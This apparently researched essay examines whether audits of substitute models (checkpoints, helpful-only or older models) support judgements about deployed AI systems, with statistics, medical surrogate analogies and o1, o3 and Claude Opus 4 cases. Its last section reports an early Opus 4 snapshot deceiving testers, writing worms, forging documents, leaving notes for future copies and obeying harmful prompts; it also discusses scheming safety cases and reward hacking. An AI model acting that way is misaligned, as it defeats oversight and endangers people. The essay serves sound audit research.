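# Can tests of a substitute model support a judgement about the deployed AI model?

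## Why auditors often test a different model from the one in use

An AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds AI models, covering the models, how the company runs them and what it says about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general meaning of an audit, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. For the most capable ("frontier") systems, the paper also requires the auditor to be a third party, to both verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, and to have deep, secure access to non-public information.

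Many of the decisions in an audit concern thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protection. Capability here means what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the release on 1 September, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 threshold). It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon (its CB-2 threshold).

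Auditors may also have to decide whether safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing harm, hold, and whether a developer's claims are true. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026, it reported about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust, a claim an auditor could check (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

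All of these judgements concern the deployed model, the one that users or company staff are running, but testers have often tested a different model. Any model they test in place of the deployed one is a substitute model. Differences between the two can arise at several points in a model's life.

### One model from training to release

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculation, and weights, which are the billions of learned numbers used in that calculation to turn an input into a response. The architecture and weights together define the model, so changing the weights produces a different model, even if the name stays the same.

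Training sets a model's weights. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic began with pretraining, a large initial stage of training on text from the internet, other datasets, and material generated by other models. It saved copies of the weights at various points during training. Anthropic calls these copies snapshots, but they are more commonly called checkpoints. A checkpoint is a complete working model that testers can question like any other, but it doesn't include the changes made by later training.

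After pretraining comes post-training, which shapes a model's skills, refusals and conduct. Anthropic used it to turn the raw model into an assistant that follows the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. By this stage, Anthropic had both the version intended for release and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training (the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests), versions without it, or both. The results in the system card come from the final snapshots unless Anthropic notes otherwise, but Anthropic ran most of those tests itself, so this assurance applies more to its own tests than to those run by outside testers.

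Anthropic then released one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. By the definition above, Fable and Mythos are one model, so a capability test of Mythos also tests Fable's weights. A test of whether safeguards hold does not carry over in the same way, because the two products have different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2's classifiers (programs that screen requests) block a cybersecurity question, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology questions. A Fable user can therefore receive an answer produced by different weights.

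The harness around a model's weights (the prompts, tools, memory and retries that let the model carry out a task) can also alter results a good deal. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the standing prompt on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for the mistake of auditing a model in one setting and treating the result as true of another. This can happen after routine changes, such as when a company enables a new tool, relaxes a filter, or changes the rule that decides which of several models handles a request. The weights stay the same, so the tested model is not a substitute, but the auditor's result may still describe a system that nobody uses.

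Developers continue to change models after release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes by where they occur. Further post-training alters the weights, as does quantization, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Other changes affect only the surrounding system, such as prompts, classifiers and routing, or the surface through which people use the model, as when a chatbot and the developer's programming interface behave differently. Product names don't reliably reveal these changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, but the name has referred to several successive models.

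Abraham and Bucknall also examined nine companies and found none that published information an outsider could use to verify that the model a company serves is the one its safety documents describe. Their study relied on public documents and ordinary access, so a company may well hold this information internally, but an auditor would have to ask for it.

### The kinds of substitute and the reasons for them

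The most common substitute is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, usually because the final weights do not exist when testing has to start. Companies want outside results before release, but they keep training the model until shortly before then. Miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates of such tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had from 2 to 9 April 2026 to test two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch.

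Short testing windows leave little room to repeat the work when a newer checkpoint arrives. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators with more time can design, debug and rerun their own tests, but that long evaluations take up a developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

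In the same report, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints in place of the finished model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI is in a position to know and may be right, but an outsider who has only the checkpoint cannot verify the claim. The final model is also not always the stronger one. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR received was better at AI research and development than the model Anthropic released.

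Developers can avoid some of this. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, but for the earlier o3 it also gave them final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). An assessor with both can repeat at least part of the test on the launch candidate and see whether the result changes.

Auditors use a smaller or older model, which is a more distant substitute, mostly because of cost. Some tests for misuse involve fine-tuning, or training the model further on specialised data, to find out what a determined person could get from it. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after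 fine-tuning, but gave no corresponding result for newer models. Readers therefore had to infer from GPT-4o what o3-mini could do after fine-tuning.

Sometimes the deployed model is no longer available to test. Developers replace and then withdraw models, so an auditor who later wants to repeat a result or investigate an incident may find only the successor. Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access to superseded models because nobody can independently replicate an evaluation on a model that has been withdrawn. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as a separate way for the link between evaluation and model to break, because a document may name the exact version the company tested even though that version is no longer accessible. Evaluators also cannot test models that do not exist yet, and can only infer what those models will be able to do from existing ones, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024)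 observe in *Declare and Justify*.

Testers often want a version that the developer has altered for testing, even when the deployed model is available. The most common alteration removes the refusals. If a model declines to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns something about its propensity (what it tends to do in given circumstances) but very little about its capability. Capability matters because the safeguards might later fail, or a thief might take the weights and train the refusals out. Testers therefore use a version without refusals, called helpful-only, as part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns of online manipulation. The helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive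 because the test appeared saturated and its human targets were simulated. Such results are weak evidence of how the released version would respond to an ordinary user making the same request.

In other cases the auditor runs no tests and judges from documents, logs and interviews, partly because developers want to protect their secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers fear that evaluators who can fine-tune a model or inspect its classifiers will learn how to get past its defences, and that a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can allow someone to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar controls, which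 other industries already use, can probably deal with most of these risks. But setting them up takes staff time, and developers are short of people who know how to do it.

The other reason is that some models never leave the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer's holdings as a portfolio of checkpoints, post-training variants, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An audit can establish that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system that only staff use, an error they call "portfolio blindness". Outsiders have had little access to internal models, and METR has had to assess one that it could not query.

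That is beginning to change. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires, and that Apollo's access extends to some unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI kept a right to request the redaction of confidential information. He also considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

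### Substitute models and proxy tasks

Evaluators also substitute the task, which is easy to confuse with substituting the model. They can't ask a model to build a biological weapon and see whether it works, so they give it a proxy task, which is a harmless or less harmful stand-in for the dangerous one. For example, one of Anthropic's tests bearing on CB-2 is a prediction task about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier.

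Barnett and Thiergart say a proxy is valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task either. If a model could cause the harm without the skill being tested, failing the proxy does not rule out the harm. They think evaluators who know a field well might be able to justify assuming that the skill is necessary when the concern is human misuse. They see no clear way to justify this for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might find a route that no human would take.

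Many evaluations use both a proxy task, which stands in for the dangerous task, and a substitute model, which stands in for the deployed one. The argument for safety then has two steps. Suppose an early checkpoint fails the virus-shell task. The auditor first infers that the deployed model would fail it too, and then that the deployed model could not help to design a novel weapon. Even a flawless proxy task does not support the first inference. If two more weeks of post-training gave the model the missing skill, the result would be accurate for the checkpoint but would not apply to the deployed model. An auditor who tests the exact weights in use avoids the first inference, but the second still depends on the proxy task.

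Any substitute, whether an old model, a small one or a version without refusals, requires the same inference to the deployed model as a checkpoint does. What must an auditor know about the two models before applying a result from one to the other?

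## What must hold for one model's results to count for another

An auditor who applies a substitute's test result to the deployed model is making a claim about the difference between the two. Let S be the share of tasks of a certain kind that the substitute can solve, and D the share that the deployed model can solve under the same conditions. Then

D = S + G

where G, the gap, is the number of percentage points by which the deployed model is ahead. If the deployed model is worse, G is negative. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because testing the substitute gives evidence about S and none about G. G depends on whatever separates the two models, such as three more weeks of training or a tenfold difference in size.

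### Why a dangerous substitute proves more than a harmless one

An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot reach a given threshold. If the threshold is a score of T, the auditor must show that S + G is below T, which requires upper bounds on both S and G. To conclude that the deployed model is dangerous, the auditor must show that S + G is at least T, which requires lower bounds on both.

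A lower bound on G is usually easier to justify. Developers train models to make them more capable, and the deployed model is usually later or larger than the substitute, so for many skills an auditor can reasonably assume that G is at least zero. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an early checkpoint solves 140 of 200 tasks. Allowing for chance, its true rate is probably at least 63%, so the deployed model would fall below the threshold only if later training had lowered that rate by more than 13 points. An auditor who knows of nothing in the training that would cause such a drop can reasonably conclude that the deployed model has the dangerous capability.

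If the checkpoint solves only a few tasks, the same assumption makes the result less useful to the auditor, because it implies that D is probably higher than S by an unknown amount. Without further evidence, D could be as high as 100%.

Engineers face a related problem when they replace software. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues study how to use an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that people think is better. If the replacement is better, the old record overstates how often the new system will fail, so relying on that record is cautious. The opposite holds for dangerous capabilities, because a more capable model is more dangerous and the old model's record understates the danger.

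Google DeepMind has relied on an upper bound of this kind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The model's documentation sets an "alert threshold" for each critical capability level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. The distance between the two levels is therefore an allowance for G. The reviewers object that some of the underlying skills, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make products more useful, so the company will be working to improve them. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

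A finding that the substitute is dangerous may also not apply to the deployed model, if later training removed the dangerous ability. A developer may remove it deliberately, by training the model to lose its knowledge of a hazardous subject, or by accident, when training on one skill weakens another. G can be negative even for a general skill, as it was for AI research between the early and released versions of Mythos 5.2.

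The assumption has little support for propensity, because one purpose of post-training is to change how a model behaves. If a checkpoint deceives its testers, the developer may train the deception out, and the deployed model may be honest. A well-behaved checkpoint may also start behaving badly after further training. An auditor who wants to apply a finding about behaviour to another model needs evidence about the training in between, whether the finding is favourable or unfavourable.

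The two mistakes also have different consequences. A mistaken finding of danger leads a developer to add protection that the model doesn't need, and a test of the deployed model can correct it. A mistaken inability claim leads a developer to release a dangerous model without that protection. Barnett and Thiergart write that developers usually act when a model succeeds at the test tasks, for example by withholding it, and implicitly treat failure as a sign that release is safe. Inferring safety from failure is harder to justify than acting on success, especially when the tested model is a substitute.

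### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer's threshold is 50% of a set of tasks, and an auditor tests a checkpoint that solves 4 of 20. Its observed score is 20%, but with so few tasks, the exact 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 6% to 44%. A model that would solve 44% of such tasks on average would solve four or fewer out of 20 about one time in 40.

All of that interval lies below 50%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the checkpoint is below the threshold. To say the same of the deployed model, the auditor needs an upper bound on G. The developer has scores for five earlier checkpoints and the final models that came from them, and the final models scored 2, 5, 9, 14 and 18 points higher than their checkpoints. A cautious auditor adds the largest gain to the interval's upper limit and gets about 62%, which is above 50%, so the inability claim fails.

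The auditor then runs a longer test, and the checkpoint solves 40 of 200 tasks. The observed score is still 20%, but the upper limit falls to about 26%. Adding 18 points gives about 44%, so the claim passes.

How safely we can assume that the sixth gain will be no more than 18 points depends on whether the gains are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If all six gains are exchangeable and no two are equal, each has the same chance of being the largest. The sixth gain therefore exceeds the largest of the five past gains with probability 1/6, or about 17%. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses the general form of this result, in which a new value added to n past values is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

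With n past pairs, the chance that the next gain exceeds all of them is 1/(n + 1), so an auditor who wants to be 95% sure that the largest past gain bounds the next one needs at least 19 pairs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general rule. When the n past values are sorted from smallest to largest, the 95% bound is the value at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 pairs that is the 19th value, the largest. With five pairs it is the sixth, which doesn't exist, so five pairs can't support any finite bound at 95% confidence.

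More testing of the checkpoint doesn't shrink this error. If the auditor ran a million tasks and learned S exactly, the chance of a gain above 18 points would still be 1/6. There is also a chance of at most 2.5% that the checkpoint's true rate lies above the upper limit, so the total risk that D exceeds the auditor's figure could be as high as 19%. The auditor would need 39 pairs to bring the total down to 5%. In the longer test, a gain slightly above 18 points would not put the model over the threshold, since the sum is 44%. But the five past gains don't limit how far above 18 points a sixth might be.

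Even these figures assume exchangeability, which may well be false. Suppose the gains of 2, 5, 9, 14 and 18 points came from successive releases in that order. Five exchangeable gains would appear in rising order only once in 120 times, so it would be more plausible that the developer was putting increasing effort into the last stage of training. The next gain would then probably be larger than 18 points. The five pairs may also provide less evidence than five independent pairs would. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that comparisons among related models with shared benchmarks aren't independent replications. Five pairs from one model family may share a training method that the developer has since abandoned.

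Chance also affects the past gains, because each is a difference between two test scores. If the developer had used only 20 tasks for each model, the standard error of a gain would be about 13 points, and gains of 2 and 14 points could easily reflect the same true improvement. On average, noise makes the largest observed gain too big, so the margin will tend to be too cautious. But noise also makes it hard to tell whether the true gap varies from one model to the next.

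### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Trials that measure death or disability can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, for example, examines whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can serve as a surrogate for lasting disability at two years.

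Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed what he called "a rather restrictive criterion". If a trial tests whether a treatment affects the surrogate, that test must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture the whole of the treatment's effect. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out the main condition as an equation, which in words is

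rate of true endpoint, given surrogate and treatment = rate of true endpoint, given surrogate alone

The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint, or the equation could hold for a measurement unrelated to the disease. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in some other way. Two patients with the same blood pressure will have different risks of a heart attack depending on whether they took the drug, so blood pressure fails the criterion.

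In an AI audit, the substitute's score (S) corresponds to the surrogate, the deployed model's score (D) to the true endpoint, and the training that separates the two models to the treatment. The criterion requires that, once the auditor knows S, knowing what the developer did between the two models would not improve the prediction of D. For example, two developers might each have a checkpoint that solves 20% of a set of biology tasks. One trains its model on conversational style for the next two weeks, and the final model solves 22%. The other trains its model on laboratory problems for the same period, and the final model solves 45%. The checkpoint score fails the criterion because it did not capture the effect of this later training.

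Testers score a checkpoint before the remaining training takes place, so the score cannot reflect what that training does. This makes a checkpoint a weaker surrogate than a medical one such as blood pressure, which doctors measure after the patient has started taking the drug, so the measurement can reflect the drug's effect. The criterion could hold only if the remaining training had much the same effect whatever the developer chose to do, and auditors should not assume that.

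Prentice's criterion has proved too strict for medicine as well. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that researchers can't easily verify it. Statisticians have increasingly turned to pooling the results of many trials, as Weir and Taylor recount. Pooling lets them check whether, across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. In an AI audit, a record of past pairs of substitute and deployed models serves the same purpose.

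Researchers can use the pooled trials to calculate a "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the treatment affects the true endpoint. In the invented example, the equivalent cutoff is 32%, the 50% threshold minus the 18-point margin. The checkpoint's upper limit has to be below that, so it may solve at most 2 of 20 tasks, or about 50 of 200.

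*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same statistics to products built on language models. A company changes a prompt or swaps a model, sees a better score on an internal test, and wants to know whether users will benefit. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion and the pooled approach are logically independent. The criterion can hold exactly within every past change even if the size of the improvement on the test doesn't predict the benefit to users. The improvement can also predict the benefit when the criterion fails, so an auditor without a full account of how training alters a model might still make good predictions from past pairs.

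Even many past cases may not yield a usable prediction. When Schultzberg tried his method on 183 past interventions in the Upworthy Research Archive, the relationship between the early measure and the final outcome was weak, even though both measurements were precise. Under his decision rule, all 183 needed a live experiment. The equivalent in an AI audit would be to test the deployed model every time.

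He also describes a problem with trusting a surrogate. If a company releases changes based on internal tests alone, it stops measuring the real outcome for those changes, so it can't notice when the tests no longer predict that outcome. He suggests running the live experiment anyway for a random selection of these changes. A developer that skips the final test whenever a checkpoint looks harmless would likewise stop collecting the paired checkpoint and final results that justify skipping it. It could avoid this by testing the final weights of a random selection of releases.

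### NIST's method for proxy systems

*Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST CSWP 31), deals with AI systems whose failure could seriously harm the public. For tests that are too dangerous or too expensive to run on such systems, it proposes using a similar system that is not critical. In its main example, engineers use a robot vacuum cleaner, a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower as proxies to test how a self-driving car avoids obstacles.

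The engineers first establish how critical the system is. They then look for proxies by comparing candidates with it in five respects: physical environment, purpose, operational characteristics (such as whether it moves and how much harm it could do), learning algorithms, and development techniques such as the programming language. Next they run ordinary tasks on the proxies and the critical system to check that they are similar. If they are, the engineers list the ways each proxy could go wrong, such as a broken camera or a hacked algorithm, rank these by risk, and test them on the proxies.

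An AI auditor could borrow the engineers' step of comparing the proxy directly with the critical system. If a dangerous biology test is too expensive to repeat on the deployed model, the auditor could run cheap, harmless tests on both models. A large difference would be a reason not to rely on the substitute. Close agreement would be weaker evidence for relying on it, because later training can improve one skill and leave most others unchanged. The comparison also requires access to the deployed model, which an auditor may not have.

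The method doesn't produce a bound on G. Laplante and colleagues provide scales from 0 to 9 for some characteristics, but they call the scales' granularity arbitrary and don't say how similar two systems must be, or how large an error to expect when they are that similar. In their example, the vacuum cleaner and the car have the same entries except for social consequences, where the car scores 9 and the vacuum cleaner 0. Both score 9 for risk to humans. Two checkpoints of one language model would match in all five respects whether the later one had gained 2 points or 18.

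Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a proxy depends on equivalent training data, and that this equivalence "may be impossible to achieve". With two checkpoints, the difference in training data may be what makes the later model dangerous. Their paper illustrates its process with examples but reports no experiment in which a proxy's results correctly predicted those of a critical system.

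### What an auditor needs to know about the two models

To bound G, an auditor has to know which weights the testers used, which weights are in use now, and what the developer did to get from one to the other. A product name doesn't give this information, so Abraham and Bucknall gave companies credit for a published safety evaluation only if the evaluation described the tested model precisely enough to distinguish it from materially different versions.

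But knowing how a developer made a system doesn't settle how it will perform. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When other researchers tested two vendors' tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. An auditor can use ancestry to decide which skills are likely to have changed, but must measure them to find out by how much. A regulator may have its own legal test for whether two models are similar, but passing that test would not change the size of G.

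The auditor also needs to know that elicitation was comparable. Otherwise, a difference between the two models' scores could partly reflect how they were tested. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. A tester who allowed the substitute one attempt would badly underestimate what the deployed model could do for someone who tried ten times and could recognise a correct answer. Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers who fail to draw out a model's full capabilities may wrongly conclude that it can't do a task.

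How much elicitation a test needs depends on which attackers the auditor is worried about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a model cannot assist serious cyberattacks, accepts limited elicitation where the likely attackers are unsophisticated. It requires a more thorough process for more sophisticated attackers, and notes that tools, surrounding software and fine-tuning can all improve performance dramatically.

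Smaller technical details matter too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what testers should record when they compare two checkpoints, including the exact prompt, the numerical precision, and the limit on how much text the model may generate. If that limit is too low, the score may be invalid. The paper also recommends keeping the result for each task, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others and leave the total unchanged. For example, a checkpoint and the final model might each solve 20% of the tasks, but the final model might solve several dangerous ones that the checkpoint couldn't.

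A record of past pairs is harder to get. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that track records for forecasts of model capabilities did not exist, and that there might be few generations of models in which to build one before models became dangerous. A developer that released a model every two months would need more than three years to collect 19 pairs. By then its training methods would probably have changed so much that the oldest pairs would no longer help predict the next. Developers could collect pairs faster by pooling them, but they train their models differently, so a gain at one company may be a poor predictor of the next gain at another.

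An auditor with only a few pairs has to rely partly on judgement to choose a margin, the allowance for how far the deployed model may exceed the substitute. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model which performs better in the real world than in the test still doesn't have the dangerous capability. Lowering the substitute's threshold from 50% to 32% has the same effect as adding 18 points to its score. As models' scores approach 50%, the margin takes up most of the remaining gap. If a substitute checkpoint really can solve 35% of the tasks, further testing won't bring its upper limit below 32%. The auditor then has to find evidence for a smaller margin, test the deployed model itself, or give up the inability claim.

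## Earlier checkpoints of the same model

A checkpoint is usually the closest substitute an auditor can get. It shares the deployed model's architecture and most of its training, so the gap between their scores depends on what the developer does in the last days or weeks before release. Outside testers have examined early versions of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview. For all of these except o1, there are also results from a later version on the same or similar tests.

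### What can change before release

Developers often spend the remaining time on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, the developer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This mainly raises capability, especially in the skills being scored. It can also affect propensity, because a model that finds a way to score well without doing the task may learn to cheat.

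Safety training mainly changes propensity, though refusals can also lower a model's score on capability tests.

The developer may also add a dataset or leave one out. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes both. The pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive AI, and an early checkpoint sometimes repeated fictional details from them, such as instructions from an invented chicken company. Anthropic added a small dataset that trained the model to respond to such prompts as an older Claude model would, and this removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic had also mistakenly left out a dataset that taught the model how to handle harmful instructions, and this omission mattered much more.

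Compression, such as storing the weights at lower precision, usually makes a model somewhat less capable. If tests show that the uncompressed checkpoint can't do a task, it is therefore cautious to conclude that the compressed, deployed model can't either. But compression may also change the model's behaviour, and an auditor can't assume that the change is for the better.

When Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4, some did better on tests related to weapons and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. An auditor therefore needs a separate margin for each skill.

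### METR's test of an earlier o1

On 31 January 2025, METR published evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested how well the models carry out longer tasks on their own and how skilled they are at AI research. For o1, METR tested an earlier checkpoint that OpenAI had provided. It did not test the released o1 or o1-pro, a version that uses more computation for each answer. OpenAI disclosed this in its system card, but at least one commentator who had read the card in detail still assumed that METR had tested the finished model.

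METR tested only the checkpoint, so its evaluation does not measure how much ability the later training added. The checkpoint's own ability was also uncertain. METR classed many of its failures as spurious, meaning that they had a cause other than lack of skill, such as trouble with the format for using tools. With previous models, a small amount of work had fixed about half of these failures. Commentators at the time discussed a spurious share of 70%. If that was right, fixing half of them would have removed about 35% of all failures, and a model that had solved 30% of its tasks could have solved as many as 54%.

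METR had the same difficulty with o1-preview, an earlier release. It found that the model did not outperform the best public model, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. A few days of work on the harness had already improved performance substantially. METR's evaluation of o1 therefore provided neither of the upper bounds needed for an inability claim about the released model, and METR did not claim otherwise.

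### OpenAI's o3, before and after release

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a different model under that name in April 2025. ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds benchmarks, tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version, o3-preview, scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

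All four scores come from the same semi-private set of puzzles, so a change of test doesn't explain the fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would differ by as much as 76 against 53 out of 100 only about once in 1,000 comparisons. On the medium setting, the released model returned no answer to seven puzzles, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong. Even if it had answered all seven correctly, it would have scored only 60%.

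The remaining differences are in the weights and the computation. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the two models were different and that it had tuned the released one for chat and other products. It said the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. These are differences in the weights. OpenAI also said that the released product did not offer the level of computation available to the preview.

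A rough calculation shows that we can learn little from the published figures about the relative size of the two effects. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) notes that the low-compute preview cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 a puzzle. The released o3 cost $2.52 a puzzle on medium, but on the harder ARC-AGI-2. If we take price as a crude guide to computation, the preview used nearly seven times as much per puzzle, or between two and three doublings.

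Moving the released model from the low to the medium setting roughly doubled the cost and added 12 points. At that rate, the preview's extra computation could explain the whole 23-point difference. But the preview needed 172 times as much computation to gain 12 points, which is less than two points per doubling. At that rate, the extra computation would explain only four or five of the 23 points, and the rest would have to come from the difference in weights. Testers would have to run both models with the same amount of computation to separate the two effects.

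ARC Prize also tried the released model on its high setting. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not treat this as a score, because the puzzles whose answers came back first tended to be easier. An auditor who did treat the 82% as a score could have concluded that the released model was as good as the preview.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the test changed as well. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, treats the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

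BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch's point that OpenAI's result may have come from an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's came from 290. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 of the 180 problems and Epoch's to about 29 of the 290. If the larger set contains all of the older one, and every problem the released model solved came from the older part, its score on that part would be 29 out of 180, or 16%, still well short of OpenAI's 25%. The change of test set could therefore explain some of the fall but probably not all of it.

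An auditor comparing the two versions would also want to know whether either was trained on FrontierMath problems, which an outsider can't check. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to its problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained any model on them.

In both cases the substitute's score overestimated the performance of the product that customers received. An overestimate is the safe kind of error when the claim is that a model cannot do something. The preview's scores were also good evidence of what OpenAI could do internally with the older weights and a larger budget.

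### Apollo Research's test of an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and published Apollo's summary in the system card. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and judged the snapshot not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, even internally.

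Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". None used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant. The deception rates therefore reflect unusual instructions and are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic agreed that the increase in deception over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was highly concerning.

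Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. When Anthropic gave early snapshots a prompt describing them as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed orders for fentanyl and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then discovered that it had omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It put the dataset back and, because it didn't think the omission explained everything, changed its safety training in several other ways.

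In one test, Anthropic asked the models to serve as the software behind a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

Anthropic released Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed, from its own tests of similar scenarios, that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not asked Apollo back to test the final version, but thought well of the system card overall and considered companies that disclose no such risks far worse.

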